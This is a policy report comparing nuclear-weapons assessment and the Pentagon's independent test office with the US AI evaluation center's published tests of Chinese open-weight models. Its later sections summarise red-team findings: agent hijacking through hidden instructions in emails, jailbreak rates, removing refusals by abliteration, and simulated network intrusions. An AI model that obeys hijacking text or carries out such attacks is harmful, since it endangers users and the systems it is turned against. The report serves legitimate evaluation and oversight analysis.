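Goodwin and Juzaitis wrote that the laboratories should have confidence in a weapon only if the margin "significantly" exceeds the uncertainty for every critical factor. GAO pointed out that they did not define "significantly". How large the ratio of margin to uncertainty needs to be depends on how uncertainty is defined. If it is the largest possible error, a ratio of 1.5 is safe, because the margin cannot fall to zero. If it is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 1.5 leaves about a 7% chance of failure, compared with roughly 0.1% for a ratio of 3. An official given only the ratio cannot tell which definition was used.

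### What the reviewers found wanting

In a 2006 audit, GAO called the method highly promising but found it was at an early stage. Livermore and Los Alamos were calculating and combining uncertainties differently. Two textbook methods, which are not the laboratories' own, show how much the choice can matter. If U in the example came from independent errors of 6 and 8 units, a common formula would take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 10 and a ratio of 3. A more cautious analyst might add the errors, which gives 14 and a ratio of about 2.1.

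The two laboratories also disagreed about whether to give a ratio. Livermore calculated one for an important way the W80 warhead could fail. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate one for the W76, partly because it feared that customers such as the Defense Department would think the method more formal than it was. That concern was reasonable, since a number with a decimal point looks more certain than the judgments behind it. But without a number, an official cannot easily see that confidence has fallen since last year.

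NNSA's own scientific advisers said in 2004 that they had seen no evidence of any method, even in principle, for turning the separate margins into an overall probability that the explosive package would work. The laboratories replied that they did not attempt this and instead checked that each margin was larger than its uncertainty. Yet GAO's 2007 audit describes Sandia combining probabilities for the nuclear and nonnuclear parts into a single reliability figure for each weapon type. The probability for the nuclear part presumably rests partly on expert judgment.

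The watch list is another weak point, because the laboratories can't calculate a margin for a failure that nobody has thought of. The advisers warned that the method would be valid only if the laboratories identified all the critical ways a weapon could fail. JASON, a panel of scientists that NNSA asked to review the method in 2004, found that the margin was large compared with the uncertainty for most of the failures already identified. According to GAO, the panel also found that scientists disagreed about whether expert judgment was part of the method. Laboratory officials later insisted that expert judgment would always be part of it.

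NNSA regarded the advisers' work as a "friendly review". A senior official passed their recommendations to the laboratory directors and told them to act on them as they saw fit. Two years later, the directors had not fully done so. GAO also found that NNSA's plans gave conflicting completion dates and that the agency did not formally require annual technical reviews. NNSA had declared the method 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show how they measured such progress. NNSA accepted that it needed to manage the work better but complained that GAO had given it too little credit.

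GAO made five recommendations, and the web page for its *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) now marks all of them "Closed – Implemented". NNSA issued a policy with common definitions for the three laboratories, held regular meetings with them and linked their performance targets to the method. GAO also gives a reason for each closure. One recommendation was for a *formal requirement* to hold annual technical reviews. GAO closed it because NNSA had held annual reviews and several major ones, but its explanation does not mention any formal requirement. A reader who saw only the status would think that NNSA had done exactly what GAO asked.

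The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the method in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). One chapter, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, called it "a sound and valuable framework". But the National Academies wanted better ways to identify and combine uncertainties, and found that the laboratories had not finished identifying the critical stages of an explosion and their margins. A senior manager at Sandia told them that measuring uncertainty was "a goal at this point, not a reality", although the method had been in development for at least six years.

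### How far the comparison holds

The weapons that GAO listed in 2006 entered the stockpile between 1970 and 1996. A 14-month assessment is reasonable for a warhead that has been in service for decades, and comparing each year's report with the last makes sense because the weapon is the same. But an AI developer may release several new models in that time, so an evaluator who followed the same schedule would often describe models that few people still used.

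The government also owns the warheads. Its staff can take one apart whenever they choose, and the two secretaries who sign the letter run the departments that maintain and operate the weapons. CAISI can only ask a company for access or for a fix. But it has the advantage of not having built the models it tests, so it needs outsiders to challenge its findings less than the weapons laboratories do, though it needs them just as much to challenge its methods.

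NNSA spent over $7 billion in five years on the six research programs that supported its assessments. That is about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly 150 times CAISI's current budget, before allowing for inflation. The laboratories can also check their simulations against records of real nuclear explosions. CAISI could not reproduce this system, but it could adopt the rules about reporting, because forbidding superiors to edit a report or listing every finding that is still open costs very little.

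Margins and uncertainties are harder to transfer to AI. A warhead's failure threshold depends on physics, even if scientists do not know exactly where it is, while the threshold at which an AI model becomes dangerous depends partly on the people using it and on how well their targets defend themselves. Random inspection suits a stockpile because corrosion is not deliberate, but an attacker looks for the weakest point in a filter and tells others where it is. Larch's filter might stop nine attacks in ten in March and only five in ten in June, even if the developer changed nothing.

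## The Pentagon's independent tester and its annual report

The nuclear laboratories mostly assess their own designs, but in 1983 Congress created a post outside the organizations that develop and buy aircraft, ships, missiles and military software to judge the tests of these systems. The post is called Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's office, known as DOT&E, checks whether an ordinary military unit can do its job with a new system in conditions close to combat. It reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

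### Why the office stands apart

The people who buy a weapon usually want it to pass its tests. A program manager may have spent years and several billion dollars on an aircraft, and a bad result can delay production or end the program. Congress therefore kept the Director out of the buying process. Under section 139 of Title 10, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, the President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The President can dismiss the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

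The Director's role in developmental testing, the earlier engineering tests that guide a design, is limited to giving advice, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. The office therefore rarely judges a design it helped to shape. The armed services must give the Director access to their records and data and admit observers on request, whereas CAISI has to negotiate access with each developer. The services' test agencies run most of the tests, but DOT&E approves their plans in advance, sends observers and writes its own evaluation.

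Section 4171 gives the buyers a reason to cooperate. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a service cannot take a major program beyond low-rate production (small early batches) until it has completed initial operational testing. PolicyRisk explains that contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and that tests based only on computer models or simulations do not count. Biden's memorandum was less strict, because it let CAISI's annual report draw on tests that developers had run on their own models.

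The Director cannot veto a purchase, however. The Pentagon approved the F-35 fighter for full-rate production in March 2024, a month after DOT&E had reported serious shortcomings in it, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead*. The Pentagon can also start using a weapon before the Director has reported on it, but the Director must then report as soon as possible.

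### Adequacy before performance

Every DOT&E evaluation covers both the adequacy of the testing and the performance of the system. The program entries in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) cover adequacy first. They then report whether the system is effective (a unit can accomplish its mission with it), suitable (it is reliable, maintainable and usable enough for service) and survivable (it can withstand attack, including cyberattack), and they end with recommendations.

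For DOT&E to consider a test adequate, the plan must produce enough data for a credible judgment, cover realistic threats and surroundings, and use equipment representative of what the factory will deliver. Any simulations also need checking against reality. DOT&E approves the plan before testing begins, so it sets the standard before anyone knows the result and can later point out where the testers departed from it.

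A test can be adequate for one verdict but not for another. The Air Force tested an upgrade to its F-22A fighter without instruments that could accurately determine during a mock battle which aircraft would have been shot down. DOT&E considered the testing adequate to judge suitability and survivability but not effectiveness, so it gave no verdict on effectiveness. It found the upgraded aircraft unsuitable because the Air Force could not maintain it without the manufacturer's help. If CAISI had summed up a year of AI tests as "adequate", the President could not have known which verdicts the tests supported.

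### When a weak test gives a good result

If the results look good but the testing was inadequate, an official should conclude that the system's performance in combat is still unknown, because the testers observed it only in the conditions they managed to create, which were probably easier.

The Army's IFPC Increment 2, for example, is a launcher meant to shoot down threats such as cruise missiles and drones. In a 2024 trial, soldiers used it to defeat some of the threats it is supposed to stop. The trial was also meant to include many simulated engagements, but the simulation failed to produce a missile flight in most of them. DOT&E discarded the simulated results, which left two live missile tests as its evidence on effectiveness, and asked for more live testing. The Army sent prototypes to South Korea in fiscal 2025 anyway. That may have been sensible if the alternative was a weaker defense,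 but it meant accepting an unknown risk.

Bad results from a weak test can still be informative. In the same trial, the crew completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads because the reload vehicles kept breaking down, a problem that was clear without a more realistic test.

In tests of dangerous AI capabilities, failure is the reassuring result. The imaginary model Rowan, for example, failed in most of its attempted break-ins. An official should therefore be most suspicious that a test was too weak when a weapon succeeds or an AI model fails.

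A weapon's success in combat can still leave questions about it unanswered. In June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, very large bombs for destroying bunkers. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that all 14 had functioned as intended. A month later, DOT&E removed the program to upgrade the bomb from its oversight but still recommended that the Air Force keep funding tests of the new fuze. The program had been unable to run planned tests in fiscal 2021 and 2022, and had later cut its small-scale lethality tests by about half. The strike is good evidence about the bombs that fell on those targets, but much weaker evidence about the upgrade, which is meant to help against targets that planners know little about.

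### The F-35's entry

Many of the F-35's recent problems are in software that, like AI models, is released in successive versions. The F-35 entry in the fiscal 2025 report mainly covers two lines of software, one for aircraft with older computers and one for aircraft with newer ones.

A team from the United States, Britain and Australia tests the aircraft. In February 2024 it stopped operational testing of 30R08, the latest software for the older computers, because of critical faults and poor stability. It resumed limited testing in October and spent most of fiscal 2025 helping the developers find problems. The team wrote 17 deficiency reports that year, six of them in the most severe category, and many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. Full operational testing of 30R08 began only in September 2025, the last month of the fiscal year.

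The team completed only three of nine scheduled cyber tests, mainly because it had lost staff. The only aircraft available for those tests were permanently grounded. The team completed no formal operational tests on aircraft with the newer computers, although Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had already delivered 158 of these aircraft.

DOT&E concluded that it could not assess the effectiveness of 30R08 because the testing was inadequate. An official who read the rest of the entry would have good reason not to treat this as a neutral finding. The developers had planned three iterations of the software but needed at least thirteen, and more than 45 months after its first test flight they still had not released it to operational units.

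DOT&E did judge suitability, and found that the fleet fell short of its requirements. It also explained that the reliability figures miss some of the times pilots have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight, because the maintenance software cannot log these restarts automatically and pilots tend not to report them all. The published figures therefore make the systems look more stable than they are.

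The entry ends with seven recommendations. Six are for the program office and the services, and one is for the test team. They include fitting the test aircraft with the right equipment in time, running deeper cyber tests and recording in-flight restarts automatically.

### How the report follows up its advice

DOT&E marks four of its seven F-35 recommendations as repeats. Three date back to at least fiscal 2022, so they have now appeared in four annual reports in a row. Marking repeats is more than Biden required of CAISI. But DOT&E does not say in these notes whether the program office agreed with the advice, what it has done so far or who is responsible for finishing the work. DOT&E separately reports that the program has fixed many cyber problems and that testers have found more, but it does not match the fixes to particular recommendations.

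When a recommendation disappears, the rest of the entry sometimes explains why. For example, the entry on the Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile mentions that the Army submitted a test strategy in August 2025, as DOT&E had long recommended. If the entry gives no explanation, the reader must compare several years of reports, which has become harder. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that DOT&E had removed its links to annual reports going back 25 years. POGO put copies on its own website.

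DOT&E's record of the Army's personnel system, IPPS-A, is much better. After earlier tests found faults, the Army ran a separate "verification of fixes" test. Users no longer needed most of their workarounds, and testers found that the Army had fixed the earlier cyber problems. DOT&E also reported the remaining problems, including 4,000 to 5,000 open requests for help with problems affecting soldiers' pay, a number that had barely changed in over a year. An official can see the original problems, the retest and the remaining problems in a single entry. Larch's filter would need the same kind of record.

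A program can also leave the report before its retesting is complete. DOT&E removed a chemical weapons detector from oversight in July 2025 because its development had stabilized. The program had changed the detector's software and hardware to reduce false alarms and overheating, but had not completed the retests DOT&E needed to evaluate the detector accurately.

### The 2025 staff cut

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days, although the office could ask to keep contractors it considered necessary. He chose Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, to lead the office, and Quade signed its fiscal 2025 report to Congress as the official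 performing the Director's duties.

Published counts of the staff before the cut vary. The Washington Times (2025) reported 82 civilians and 12 people in uniform. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing GAO, gave 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The recovery has been uneven. The land weapons group went from 19 positions to 4, then rose to 5, while the cyber group has 9 of its original 10.

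Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year. The charge of redundancy has some merit, since the services have their own test agencies, but those agencies are part of the services that want the weapons.

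In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defense officials accepted that the cut to the test office could speed up weapons delivery but warned that the Pentagon could lose independent oversight. In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, POGO questioned how the office would meet its legal duty to oversee every major program, particularly without the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cut "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

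A year after the order, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who oversee individual programs said they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". When a support contract stopped, it also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

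### Coverage since the cut

DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. The fall overstates the loss of coverage, because some programs had been canceled and DOT&E had merged others on its list. Breaking Defense reported that the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The "middle tier" route lets the services develop and field weapons faster by skipping some of the usual steps, and staff told GAO they feared the services could use it to avoid certain tests. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of middle tier programs, but few were on its list by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

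The annual report identifies some tests that DOT&E did not observe, so readers know which results deserve extra caution. DOT&E could not observe a cyber test of the department's online office software in August 2025 because it was short of staff. It also did not approve the final plan or observe the main test of new software for recording patient care in the field, which it blamed on the restructuring. An earlier trial of that software had found problems that could endanger patients.

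DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which it described as comparable to the previous nine years. It gave these verdicts on performance:

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

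The percentages for a single year mean little, because the share of effective systems would have been 55% if DOT&E had judged two more of the 11 systems effective. The low number of verdicts is more worrying. DOT&E judged effectiveness for an average of about 19 systems a year over the previous nine years, compared with 11 this time. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, it lacked the data to judge at least one of effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

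The cut cannot explain all of this. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, about eight months before Hegseth signed his order, and many of the tests took place even earlier. According to Soldier Systems Daily's *DOT&E Report on Next Generation Squad Weapons, Ammunition and Fire Control* (2026), DOT&E released the report on 13 March 2026. That was about six weeks after the legal deadline of 31 January. The office said in the report that it planned to study gaps in expertise across the department's test workforce, and that it would need more specialists in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. The fiscal 2026 report would be the first to cover a full year after the cut.

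## The evaluations the US center published, 2025 to 2026

DOT&E publishes assessments of American weapons every year, including critical ones, but CAISI has no similar duty to report on American AI models. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published at least five evaluations of particular AI models, all Chinese. Its private briefings may be quite different, but these reports are the best public evidence of what the center can present to a senior official.

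The evaluations CAISI has published are a small part of its work. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements covering tests before release. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), which reported on the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Only three of the five reports on Chinese models had appeared by then. Some later accounts have credited CAISI with publishing, rather than completing, more than 40 evaluations.

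### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI published its report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three of the company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to the accompanying NIST release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

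The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks", according to NIST. But the gap varied widely between tests. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for most of the same models in a report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. On a test of repairing real software, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved about 22% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%, so GPT-5 solved 84% more. An official worried about cyberattacks would have needed the Cybench scores. On one test of general knowledge, the gap was about one percentage point.

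CAISI also tested how vulnerable the models were to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to be misled than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's release gave only the ratio, not the two success rates. The ratio could mean that attacks worked 1% of the time on the American models and 12% on R1-0528, or 8% and 96%.

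NIST reported that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse.

The remaining tests covered cost and politics. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. CAISI matched the models by performance rather than size, according to iHLS, a technology news site. CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

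Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in the release that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His claim covered all foreign AI, but CAISI's tests of one Chinese company's models are not evidence about French or Canadian ones. NIST wrote more cautiously that the security flaws and censorship "may pose a risk" to application developers, consumers and national security.

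### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

Seven months later, on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Like the other models in these reports, V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own computers. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but put it about eight months behind the American frontier. These were some of the scores:

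| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
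| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the scores using a method based on item response theory, a statistical approach to exams. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas.

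On the scale CAISI used to report these abilities, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

A single ability score is convenient for officials, but the method assumes that a model that is better at one kind of task is also better at others. V4 Pro does not fit that assumption well. It beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks but fell far behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. "Eight months behind" is an average over these areas, so the official responsible for protecting power companies needs the separate figure for hacking.

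DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. These results may differ from CAISI's because developers can choose benchmarks on which their models do well. Public test questions may also have been in a model's training data, so CAISI included two tests that are not public, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 Pro did well. This is a good safeguard against bias, but outsiders cannot check the results of the private tests.

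CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check that the model was running properly. For the hacking challenges and PortBench, it limited each model to one million weighted tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and CAISI gave more weight to tokens the model wrote than to tokens it read. A determined attacker could use more tokens, so the cyber score may understate V4 Pro's ability.

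CAISI also disclosed that it had run V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the results for the rest with its statistical model. It said its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' because its prompts, tools and budgets differ. It left two of its nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison, one because of technical problems with the American model's run.

That comparison reversed the 2025 finding. CAISI looked for American models that were neither much weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven remaining benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out what a user would spend on failed attempts.

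This time CAISI drew no policy conclusion and reported no tests of safeguards or hijacking. An official could still have drawn a policy conclusion from the eight-month gap. If the gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model similar to today's best American one in about eight months, so hospitals and water companies have roughly that long to prepare.

### What appeared after June 2026

In June 2026, news outlets reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The center still published two evaluations the next month. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai, on 17 July. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which they updated on 12 August. The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last evaluation CAISI published before the Associated Press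 reported in November that the center had stopped publishing research.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the closest of the five to something a senior official could use. Each main chapter opens with CAISI's overall judgment, followed by its results and the developer's claims. CAISI wrote that the model was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model therefore lagged by about six months overall and four in cyber, which CAISI reported separately.

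Its results on safeguards depended heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when they asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it refused none of the ten tasks. An official who saw only the first result would think the model was fairly safe. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. It resisted every public hijacking attack, but the testers' automated search for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the American models.

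CAISI was also unusually open about its methods. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. It noted that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a difference larger than the gap between most of the models on those benchmarks.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out seven days after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its planned deadline for releasing the weights. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

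The testers also placed Kimi K3 inside a simulated company network and told it to attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody gave it initial access. They added that their network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built for the attacker.

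One success in ten attempts shows that the model can succeed, but is poor evidence of how often it will. By a standard calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than those of other models because the testers based it on ExploitBench alone, as they disclosed. They did not explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark when CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, earlier in July. The difference is small, but an official comparing the two reports could mistake it for an improvement in the model.

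### Fixes for a model that anyone can download

The five reports contain many findings, and the later ones explain reasonably well how far to trust them. None of the reports records whether anyone fixed the weaknesses CAISI found, and the releases do not mention whether CAISI told the developers about them.

Such a record is hard to produce for open-weight models. When OpenAI or Anthropic finds a weakness in a model it runs on its own servers, it can add a filter for every user at once, and an evaluator can attack the filter the next day. DeepSeek can do the same for customers of its own service, but it cannot add a filter to copies that other people have already downloaded. If it releases a safer version, those people can keep using the old one.

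Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's refusals through abliteration or further training. CAISI's testers tried only prompts on GLM-5.2, so its report described the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Suppose that Larch were open-weight and that its new filter stopped nine attacks in ten. The retest would be accurate only for people who kept the filter, and attackers would remove it.

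An evaluator can still report on fixes by checking whether each new model from a company is safer than the last. NIST named R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025, although V3.1 was newer, so security had apparently worsened between the two releases. NIST did not point this out, and CAISI's V4 Pro report did not revisit the 94% jailbreak figure. In other cases, CAISI's tests had changed too much to compare results. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it used a larger set of political questions than for DeepSeek and warned readers that the scores were not comparable.

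Useful fixes may also be possible outside the model. Software companies can repair the flaws it exploits, websites that host the weights can take them down, and departments can forbid their staff to use it. An official could be told which of these had happened and whether they had worked, and someone is responsible for each. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came early enough for a government to ask Moonshot to hold the weights back. There is no public sign that anyone did, and Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had planned to test the model again after the release.

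### Criticisms of the reports

The choice of American models for comparison affects how weak a Chinese model looks. In 2025, NIST compared V3.1 with whichever American model did best on each benchmark. In the scores CAISI published that December, V3.1 beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of eight benchmarks, all but the two cyber ones. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers would have cared more about the comparison with gpt-oss. Hansen (2025), in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, pointed out that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language.

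CAISI's best defense is that it was measuring the distance to the frontier, for which the strongest American model is the right comparison. It has also become more open about its choices, and it published the rule it used to choose GPT-5.4 mini. That rule led to a result that favored the Chinese model.

The safeguard tests raise a similar problem. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' additional filters on and the Chinese models without any. This matches what users would get if they ran the Chinese models themselves. But it also means that part of the difference in results comes from how companies distribute their models, and an American open-weight model without filters might have done badly too.

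The political framing was strongest in 2025. Lutnick called the DeepSeek report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) put the "adversary" label in its second sentence. A foreign official or a skeptical American one could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that contradicted the Secretary. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), had already directed CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

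The three reports from 2026 contain no political tests and much less rhetoric, but suspicion continued. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that its V4 Pro chart showed a widening gap, whereas an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. The criticism applies better to the chart than to the text, where CAISI wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. The two organizations also use different benchmarks, so they could disagree without either being biased.

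The most serious gap is the lack of similar reports on American models, whose scores appear only for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the best model at building attacks, scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had tested Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards disabled, so the score does not show what the public could do with it. Still, someone who relied on these reports would learn a good deal about the dangers of GLM-5.2 and almost nothing about those of a model that scored more than twice as high.

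There are reasonable grounds for the difference. The Action Plan called for published results only on Chinese models. CAISI can download open weights without permission, whereas it shares its results with American developers in confidence. But these reasons are weaker for headline scores, which CAISI already publishes when it needs a comparison.

### Whether anyone used the findings

No public record connects a particular government decision to these evaluations. The Wilson Center's audit *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (27 August 2026) found that the record did not yet show how agencies used the evaluations "in procurement, critical-infrastructure, or other decisions". It suggested that confusion in the AI industry about the relevance of benchmarks could explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that CAISI did not recommend anything, so a department that reads that V4 Pro is eight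 months behind and fairly cheap still has to decide for itself whether to allow it.

An agreement listed by NIST connects CAISI's testing to federal purchasing. Under it, CAISI will support evaluations for USAi, which the General Services Administration uses to give federal agencies access to AI models. The agreement shows that officials intended to use CAISI's expertise in buying AI, but not that they have rejected a model because of it.

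Republican senator Ted Budd used the reports to argue for more of them. In a letter to two White House officials on 26 June 2026, published by his office (2026), he wrote that the DeepSeek research helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. He did not name any business that had done so. An agency may well have rejected DeepSeek after reading the 94% figure, but it would have had no duty to explain its decision to CAISI or anyone else.

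## The 2026 US shift to classified testing and White House reporting

Senator Budd's letter of 26 June 2026 responded to two events earlier that month. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for testing how well frontier models can hack. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Over the next five months, the White House finished a testing framework but did not release it, the President set up a task force to advise him on AI, and CAISI's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

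### Who tests and who decides

Section 3 of the order deals with testing frontier models. The White House text provides the following:

| Question | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|
| Who develops and maintains the tests | The Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency) |
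| Whom they must consult | The White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (through NIST's director) |
| Who decides on "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War |
| Who may see the assessments | AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
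| Regular report to the President or Congress | Not required |
| Record of fixes | Not required |
| Review of methods | Not required |

The order does not specify which organization will run the tests. The NSA seems the most likely, because its director makes the final decision and its staff have the classified expertise. But the Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the organizations' roles in technical work, such as developing the benchmarks, were unclear. The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role, so the three secretaries may ask CAISI for help but do not have to.

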